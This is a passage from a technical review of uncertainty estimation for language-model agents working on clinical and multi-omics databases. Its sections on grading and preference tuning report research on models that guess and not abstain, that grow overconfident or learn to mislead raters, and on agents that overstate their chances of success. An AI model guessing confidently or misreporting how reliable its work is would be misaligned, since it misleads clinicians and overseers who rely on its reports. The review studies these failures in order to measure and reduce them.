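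For a database agent, even the 50% would probably disappear. When the agent writes its final answer, the query result is already in its input, and it only has to copy the number. It will give "4.1" a probability close to 1 whether or not the query was right. Any uncertainty arose earlier, when the model chose between two potassium codes or left out the condition on the admission. Perplexity on the final answer alone therefore measures little more than whether the agent copied correctly, and the tokens of the query are a more promising place to measure uncertainty.

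### Grading that rewards guesses

Language models often guess when they are unsure instead of writing "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

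$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ is its error rate at sorting an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A patient's potassium value is an extreme case, and a model without the right query result can only guess it.

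The second part explains why the guessing survives later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

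$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not prove that grading makes today's models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, provide broader evidence from more than 650 experiments on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. They drew 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models with further training were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family of three models,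 the version tuned on preferences was less well calibrated than the pretrained version and the version trained to imitate good answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer a reason. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by moving some of that probability to other answers, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. This argument applies only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. When models reasoned step by step first, that condition no longer held, and their calibration on mathematics got worse, although some became underconfident. Neither condition for good calibration holds for database agents, which have usually had further training and work out their answers over several steps.

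Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they do not separate the two empirically. Qiao and colleagues come closer to separating them. They trained copies of one model that started with the same knowledge, and the copies learned either to answer or to abstain, depending on their training examples. However, Qiao and colleagues trained the copies on examples, not on benchmark scores.

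*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained from answering more often when its confidence was low, even without instructions about a threshold. In 1,000 trials, a calibrated confidence score was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as measures such as question difficulty.

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalised may not be enough to change its behaviour. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models under rising penalties for wrong answers. The models did not abstain when they should have, although their stated confidence still ranked their answers about as well as before. This suggests that a hospital can't make an existing agent cautious just by writing a penalty into its instructions. It does not refute Kalai and colleagues, who want penalties in the benchmarks that developers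 compete on.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a theory that no language model can be right on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would make no errors, but it would be much less useful than a general agent.

### Human preferences and expressed doubt

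Many chat models are also tuned on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and the chat model then trains to earn high scores from it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated confidence affects those scores by attaching either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same response. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even for responses that people had originally rejected.

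On a set of common-sense questions, models without preference tuning used a fairly wide range of confidence scores, while their tuned versions mostly gave scores near the maximum. Leng and colleagues reduced the calibration error by changing the reward, without reducing accuracy.

The bias may come more from penalising hedged answers than from rewarding confident ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedged statements and did not favour emphatic ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that preference tuning raised human approval of answers to questions by 9.4% but barely increased their correctness. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and some newer models state their confidence more accurately.

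### Stated confidence against token probability on medical questions

Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70. The probability a model assigned to its answer letter did better for every model, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87. Perplexity over the whole response was less useful than the letter's probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 for perplexity and 0.84 for the letter's probability.

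For GPT-4o, the best model, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. With the best cut-off for token probability, answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66% of the time. With stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The Brier scores barely reflect this difference, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right on 89% of questions, so reporting 89% confidence for every answer would also have scored about 0.10.

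In this test, each answer was a single letter. Li and colleagues instead used open-ended diagnoses from the same kind of exam and real emergency admissions from MIMIC, where the model chose among four abdominal diseases. They showed the model different parts of each case, such as the history with or without the imaging. Before the model answered, they asked it for the probability that it could answer correctly. Their token-based measure was the probability that the model would choose "answer now" over "seek more information".

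| Test | Model | Brier, stated | Brier, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exam, single letter (Bentegeac and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC admissions (Li and colleagues) | Kimi K2.6 | 0.131 | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| MIMIC admissions (Li and colleagues) | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.770 | 0.788 |
| US exam, free text (Li and colleagues) | Kimi K2.6 | 0.162 | 0.223 | 0.650 | 0.707 |
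| US exam, free text (Li and colleagues) | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.772 | 0.744 |

The scores are best compared within a row, because the two studies differ in their questions and in what the token probability refers to. Neither signal is better in every comparison. On the MIMIC admissions, Kimi's two signals ranked cases equally well, but the token-based one was much worse calibrated. Rescaling it to fit known outcomes lowered its Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124, slightly better than the score for the unadjusted stated confidence.

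Ren and colleagues found a similar split when they tested 27 methods on 583 diagnostic cases. Some forms of stated confidence did better on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues but much worse than token probabilities and agreement between samples on licensing-exam cases. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best signal can also depend on how researchers compare them. A team with labelled answers from its own database should therefore test both signals instead of relying on a general ranking.

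Stated confidence is more accurate in newer models, at least on exams. Boie and colleagues gave each of six models 2,000 questions from an Indian medical exam collection, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
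| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. The average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Small differences mean little, because with 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that always reported 90% would still have an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.024 by chance. Boie and colleagues did not measure discrimination.

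Models can report high confidence in errors that could harm patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,000 answers to simulated patients' questions about radiology reports from MIMIC-IV. Of the 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation, most had a stated confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed most of these errors.

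None of these studies tested database work. An exam question has a correct answer, often listed among the options, and the model answers from knowledge it already has. A database agent has to find its evidence, may get a question that has no answer, and can make a mistake at any of several steps. An ECE of 0.06 on an exam is therefore weak evidence about how well the same model would judge its own SQL.

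### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied agents on software tasks, not biomedical ones. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Another agent built on the same model then read the code, without being able to run it, and estimated the probability of success.

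The researchers collected estimates of success before, during and after each attempt. They also tried a version of the final review that told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The average predictions before the task and after the bug search are calculated here from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
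| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

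All three models greatly overestimated their success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after seeing its own solutions. Reading the finished solution did not help the agents tell successes from failures. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished the two slightly better, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

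The models reported less confidence as they worked. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell by almost the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended many that went on to succeed.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the calibration error for every model. In one task, the solution added a missing field to a list of search results. The ordinary review described this change as sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The review with the bug-finding instruction identified a later function that would drop the field again, and gave the solution a 25% chance. The solution failed. The instruction raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

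For GPT, though, the benefit came only from lowering confidence across the board. Its estimates fell by 11 percentage points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit the known outcomes worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01. Confidence fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This suggests that the search found some real problems, but these differences were not significant either.

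Always reporting the model's overall success rate, whatever the task, would have given better Brier scores than the agents' own estimates did. It would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Even the ECE of 0.01 after rescaling is not very impressive, because with an AUROC of 0.58 the rescaled estimates amount to little more than assigning about 35% to every task.

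The gap is probably a different size for hospital databases, because the software tasks needed changes averaging 107 lines, far longer than a typical query, and some database agents succeed much more often. Plausible work could well be just as reassuring there, since a query that lacks `DISTINCT` looks as sensible as a correct one. Asking a reviewer how a query might count the wrong thing is easy to try, but a stricter reviewer may also reject correct queries, as the two-stage checker in SCARE did.

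### Answers that are themselves probabilities

Sometimes the user wants a probability, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis. If the model answers "yes", its confidence in that word seems to give the patient's risk. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does for pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before the result of a diagnostic test is known.

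Researchers turned the structured records of 660 hospital patients, including vital signs and laboratory results, into one sentence per patient. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) in 16% and heart failure in 11%. Two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, each stated a probability as a percentage. The researchers also took token probabilities from the models' answers to a yes-or-no question. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the same patients' original data and tested it on patients left out of each round of training.

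The language models' token probabilities and stated confidence were both at chance level, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. The table shows the calibration errors for Llama, without information on sex, race or ethnicity.

| Method | Sepsis (43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on the original data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
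| Llama, stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on Llama's internal representation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The token probabilities had the lowest error for sepsis, but only by coincidence. They were between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient, which is not far from the 43% of patients who had sepsis but well above the rates of the other two conditions. That gap accounts for most of the error for those two conditions. The stated percentages were unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01.

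The last row shows that the language model's internal numbers contained useful information about the patients. For sepsis, XGBoost ranked patients almost as well using those numbers as it did using the original data. But XGBoost needed patients with known diagnoses for training, so the comparison is partly between a method with local training data and one without. Both language models are also several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

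Clinicians also find these estimates hard. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five written cases. For a case of suspected pneumonia, the reference range before testing was 25% to 42%. The model's median estimate was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%. After a negative test, the reference range was 10% to 19%, the model's median was 25%, and the clinicians' was 50%. The model was closer both times but still overestimated the risk.

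Gao and colleagues tested diagnoses, not the risk of death, but the same distinction applies to both. A model's confidence in a word reflects what it learned from text, while a patient's risk depends on how often similar patients had the outcome. An agent with database access can run a predictor that the hospital has checked on its own patients, or retrieve a stored score such as the APACHE IV risk of death in eICU, instead of generating the number itself.

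## Disagreement between repeated runs

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the agent several times on the same question and compare the results. Runs differ because the model picks each token at random, using the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance of being picked. If all five runs return a potassium of 3.2, that answer is probably more reliable than if three return 3.2 and two return 4.1.

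The basic method of comparing repeated runs needs neither token probabilities nor known correct answers, so it works with closed models. But it multiplies the compute needed for each question, and it cannot detect a mistake that occurs in every run.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer. For $K$ runs with answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$,

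$$A=\max_a\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_k=a].$$

Returning the most common answer is called self-consistency, and $A$ serves as the confidence in that answer. In the potassium example, the agent would return 3.2 with a confidence of 0.6.

This measure ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Entropy takes them into account. If $p_a$ is the share of runs that give answer $a$,

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a.$$

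If three runs return 3.2 and two return 4.1, the entropy of the answers is 0.97 bits. If the last two runs instead return two different values, the entropy rises to 1.37 bits, while $A$ stays at 0.6.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases, running each model 20 times per case. The table shows how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The score in the last column is the share of runs that chose an answer multiplied by the average confidence stated in those runs, so an answer chosen in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.48.

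| Model | Accuracy of majority answer | AUROC, stated confidence in first run | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, agreement × stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much with 94 cases. Entropy did about as well as simple agreement.

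GPT-4o's runs agreed with each other almost as closely as Gemini's, but GPT-4o was right far less often. Models with similar agreement between runs can therefore differ considerably in accuracy.

### Semantic entropy

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, because "Potassium was 3.2" and "The latest value is 3.2 mmol/L" would count as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

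$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting all answers equally. A separate model does the grouping by judging whether one sentence implies another, a task called natural language inference.

Suppose five runs all report 3.2, each in different words. Entropy over the exact wordings is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers, but semantic entropy is 0. If three of the answers instead mean 3.2 and two mean 4.1, semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

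Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. A model that guesses a fact it doesn't know will often guess differently next time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows, but it would catch only some errors. It could catch an agent that switches between two laboratory codes, but would miss one that leaves out `DISTINCT` every time, because that error doesn't vary between runs.

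### CoCoA

Semantic entropy measures the spread of all the sampled answers, but the user receives only one. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that a score should apply to that answer. They also found that models can give very different probabilities to sentences with the same meaning, so adding up those probabilities introduces noise.

Their method, CoCoA, compares the delivered answer $y_*$ with $M$ sampled answers $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$. A similarity function $g$ gives 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for unrelated ones. The average dissimilarity is

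$$u_{\mathrm{cons}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-g(y_*,y^{(i)})\bigr),$$

and CoCoA multiplies it by a measure of the model's token uncertainty about the delivered answer:

$$u_{\mathrm{CoCoA}}=u_{\mathrm{info}}\cdot u_{\mathrm{cons}}.$$

The token measure $u_{\mathrm{info}}$ can be, for example, perplexity or the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. If a delivered answer has similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to four samples, its average dissimilarity is 0.4. With a perplexity of 1.30, its CoCoA score is 1.30 × 0.4 = 0.52.

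Vashurin and colleagues mostly use logarithms in CoCoA, which approach 0 as the model becomes certain of its wording, while Stoisser and colleagues use perplexity itself, which never falls below 1. If perplexity in the example drops from 1.30 to 1.05, the score with plain perplexity falls from 0.52 to 0.42, while a score based on the logarithm of perplexity falls from 0.10 to 0.02. An agent that copies a query result is nearly certain of each token, so the logarithmic version could give a low score even when runs disagree strongly. Plain perplexity is probably safer for database agents.

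Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on general question answering, translation and news summaries, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), calculated up to 50% rejection. CoCoA here uses perplexity, and CoCoA Light is a version that requires less computation because it estimates the dissimilarity from a single answer.

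| Score | Questions: Llama | Questions: Mistral | Questions: Falcon | Summaries: Llama | Summaries: Mistral | Summaries: Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Dissimilarity alone | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| CoCoA | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
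| CoCoA Light | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On questions, CoCoA did better than either of its components, but it beat dissimilarity alone by only two or three hundredths. On summaries, dissimilarity alone was almost useless for Llama and Mistral. Two good summaries of the same article can cover different points, so disagreement between summaries is weaker evidence of error than disagreement between answers. The same could be true of summaries of multi-omics data.

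Adding the two components worked less well than multiplying them. Averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, which gives less weight to the answer the user sees, also worked less well.

A model's sampled answers can also be worse than its temperature-0 answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama got 55% right at temperature 0 but 23% with a single random sample. Choosing the sample most similar to the others raised accuracy only to 35%. For a model like this, it is better to deliver the temperature-0 answer and use the samples only to estimate uncertainty. The newer models in Han and colleagues' test lost little or no accuracy from voting, and Claude's accuracy rose from 49% to 55%.

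### Retrieval uncertainty

Runs can also disagree about which tables to consult. Stoisser and colleagues measure this with retrieval uncertainty, which is based on whether each run consulted each table.

If $n_t$ of the $K$ runs touch table $t$, the table's share is $q_t=n_t/K$. The binary entropy of this share is

$$H(t)=-q_t\log_2 q_t-(1-q_t)\log_2(1-q_t).$$

It is 0 if every run uses the table and reaches its maximum of 1 if exactly half of them do. Retrieval uncertainty is the average over the set $C$ of tables that at least one run touched:

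$$u_{\mathrm{ret}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C}H(t).$$

Suppose five runs look for genes whose activity is linked to survival in one type of cancer.

| Table | Runs that use it | Share | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Survival | 3 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Copy number | 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 |

The average is (0 + 0.97 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.56. The score reflects a real problem here, because two of the runs never read the survival data and so could not have tested the link.

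With five runs, the score is fairly coarse because each table can contribute only 0, 0.72 or 0.97. A table that one run opened and then ignored still contributes 0.72. The average also depends on how many tables the runs share. If three runs choose one table and two choose another, the score is 0.49 when all the runs also use two other tables, and 0.19 when they also use eight. A threshold chosen on the 45 tables of MLOmics may therefore not suit a database with thousands.

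The score is 0 whenever every run uses the same tables, even if the tables are wrong or the queries differ. In the hypothetical potassium example, the runs that returned 4.1 and 3.2 both read `labevents` and `d_labitems`. Most of the hospital-database errors described earlier, such as an invented 30-day limit or a missing set of diagnosis codes, can occur without changing which tables a run uses.

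The opposite failure occurs when a database offers two valid routes to the same fact. The intensive-care charts in MIMIC-IV repeat many laboratory values, so an agent can find a potassium result in either `labevents` or `chartevents`, each of which has its own dictionary table of codes. If three of five runs use one route and two use the other, each of the four tables has a binary entropy of 0.97, and so does the average. But if all five runs return a potassium of 3.2, the answer is more trustworthy than if they had all used the same route, because a mistake in one table's codes would probably not affect the other.

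Retrieval uncertainty is therefore easier to interpret alongside the answers:

| | Runs agree on the answer | Runs disagree on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same tables | Either correct or a shared mistake | Probably a difference in conditions, codes or calculations |
| Different tables | Two routes may confirm each other | The agent may not know where the evidence is |

Stoisser and colleagues add retrieval uncertainty to the CoCoA score, and the combined score loses these distinctions. Retrieval uncertainty alone ranked their agent's summaries less well than CoCoA did, with a PRR of 0.28 on MLOmics and 0.38 on their proprietary data.

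### Mistakes that every run makes

Agreement between runs is misleading when a model has a strong habit that leads to a wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions to provoke such habits. In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain. The researchers ran each model 15 times per question, changing the patient's age by up to ten days each time.

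The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. Agreement between runs overstated accuracy for all four top models, and smaller models were even more overconfident. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs on nine questions and wrong in at least 11 runs on eight. Only three questions had a more even mix of right and wrong answers, so even on hard questions, the model's correctness rarely varied much between runs.

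This is probably a harsh test, because Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, which makes runs more alike, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. A model that was wrong in 11 runs may also have chosen different wrong options across those runs.

*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, 2025) provides more direct evidence on tables. Entity linking means matching the text in a table cell to the right entry in a reference database, as when an agent matches "ileus" to a diagnosis code. The study used general rather than medical tables. Five small open models each made ten attempts at 2,000 cells, choosing from a list of candidates. The last column of the results table is calculated from the rounded results.

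| Model | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten, no disagreement | Wrong in all ten, some disagreement | Right in some runs | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 79% | 3% | 1% | 17% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 10% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 2% | 15% | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 6% | 36% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 1% | 17% | 67% | 6% |

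The errors in the second column of results have a disagreement score of 0, so no threshold on disagreement can catch them. They made up between 1% and 10% of all cells, but Gemma 2 2B's unanimous answers were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

TableLlama and Gemma 2 9B were the most reliable models, yet they gave the same wrong answer in every run for more than half of the cells they always got wrong. For the other three models, the share was below 15%. Disagreement may therefore become less useful as models make fewer occasional errors and mostly consistent ones remain. Han and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because agreement was most informative for their two most accurate models.

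### Predicting disagreement from one run

Five runs of an agent that can make six tool calls may require 30 calls for one question. The runs can be done in parallel, so the wait need not be five times as long, but they still use five times as much computation as a single run.

More runs bring diminishing returns. In Han and colleagues' test, the number of correct majority answers changed by at most three out of 94 between 5 and 20 runs, and agreement between runs stayed about the same. Bono and colleagues compared the entropy of TableLlama's answers in smaller samples with the entropy across all ten runs, using only the first ten tokens of each answer. The rank correlation was 0.65 for two runs, 0.77 for three and 0.89 for five. Still, five runs can easily miss an answer that the agent gives only occasionally. If an agent gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, all five runs will give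 that answer about a third of the time. With ten runs, this falls to 11%.

The sampling temperature also needs to be chosen carefully. Bono and colleagues found that low temperatures hid uncertainty, while high temperatures produced disagreement that had little to do with the question.

A cheaper option is to learn what disagreement looks like from a single run. Bono and colleagues did this in four steps:

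1. They ran the model ten times on a set of training questions and calculated the entropy of the answers.
2. From each run, they recorded the highest token probability and the entropy of the token probabilities at each of the first ten tokens of the answer.
3. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the ten-run entropy from those numbers.
4. For a new question, they ran the model once and used the predicted entropy to decide whether a person should check the answer.

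The training requires only repeated runs, with no need for correct answers. Performance levelled off once the training set reached about 10% to 20% of the dataset, or 200 to 400 questions. With a training set of 200, processing 10,000 questions would take about 11,800 runs instead of 100,000 runs.

The predicted entropy identified low-accuracy answers better than perplexity did, but generally not as well as ten real runs. For TableLlama and Gemma 2 9B, it came close to the ten-run result. CoCoA Light applies the same idea to dissimilarity, using a small neural network that takes the language model's internal representation as input. Its PRR on questions dropped by no more than 0.02. CoCoA Light therefore needs access to the model's internal state, whereas the basic version of Bono and colleagues' method needs only the token probabilities.

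Both methods learn to predict disagreement rather than error, so neither solves the problem of shared mistakes. If every run gives the same wrong answer, the correct prediction is zero disagreement. Both tests also used tasks where the model makes its decision in the answer. A database agent makes most of its decisions in its queries, so a single-run predictor would probably also have to use the SQL tokens. The transcript classifier by Song, Ward and colleagues learns from correct and incorrect answers, so in principle it avoids the problem of shared mistakes, but it needs labelled data.

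### Comparing queries, rows or summaries

An agent that works with structured data produces SQL, a result table and usually some prose, and agreement can differ between them. Comparing the SQL text overstates disagreement, because these two queries both count the people in `admissions`:

```sql
SELECT count(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM admissions;

SELECT count(*) FROM (
  SELECT subject_id FROM admissions GROUP BY subject_id
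) AS people;
```

For lookups, counts and lists of patients, the returned rows are a better basis for comparing runs. Software can compare them exactly after removing irrelevant differences, such as column names, rounding and, unless the question asks for a ranking, row order. But rows can also match by accident, as Liu and colleagues' altered queries showed, and two empty results can have different causes. The SQL is therefore a useful second check. If the rows match but the queries use different date limits or diagnosis codes, the agreement should count for less.

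Prose answers are the hardest to compare. A general similarity model may treat "Potassium was 4.1" and "Potassium was 3.2" as nearly equivalent. Vashurin and colleagues warn that such models can miss subtle errors in tasks that require precise reasoning. They also found that the best similarity function depends on the task. Natural language inference worked better for conversational and trivia questions, while a model trained to rate sentence similarity worked better for translation.

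Stoisser and colleagues used the sentence-similarity model for their multi-omics summaries. In their example, the summary from one run links high activity of three genes to shorter survival, and the summary from another run reports no link. These statements contradict each other but share a topic and many words, so a model trained to detect contradictions might distinguish them better than the similarity model does. A single score for the whole summary can also hide one unstable claim among nine stable ones. Splitting each summary into claims and comparing the gene, the direction of the effect and the supporting numbers across runs would show which claim to withhold.

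## Confidence over the steps of a run

The estimates described so far mostly attach one number to a finished answer. But an agent makes several decisions before it answers, such as which table to read, which code to use and which rows to keep, and any of them can be wrong. Multiplying the confidence estimates from each step can give the wrong overall probability, even if every estimate is perfectly calibrated.

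### Why multiplying step confidences fails

Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is calibrated. Their product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

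The step confidences contain no information about how the errors are linked. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of two steps and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product is right only if $\rho$ is 0. In database work, the correlation is probably positive, because later queries build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent finds the right potassium code in 80% of runs, and its next query is right exactly when the code is. Each step is right 80% of the time, so the product is 64%, but both steps are right in 80% of runs.

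A valid product uses the probability that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. With $Y_t=1$ if step $t$ succeeds,

$$\Pr(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{t-1}=1).$$

In the potassium example, this gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An agent can't easily supply these probabilities, because it doesn't know whether its earlier steps were right.

Even the valid product gives the run's success rate only if a single failed step makes the whole run fail, but agents can often repair a failed step. In the invented potassium run, for example, the agent noticed the wrong date and corrected its query. Some systems encourage such repairs by making the agent reflect when its confidence is low.

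Lin and colleagues measured how often repairs work in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. After the first wrong step, the two models they tested recovered the lost progress in about 60% of runs. But only 10% of one model's runs with an error and 8% of the other's went on to succeed, because the repairs had used up too many steps.

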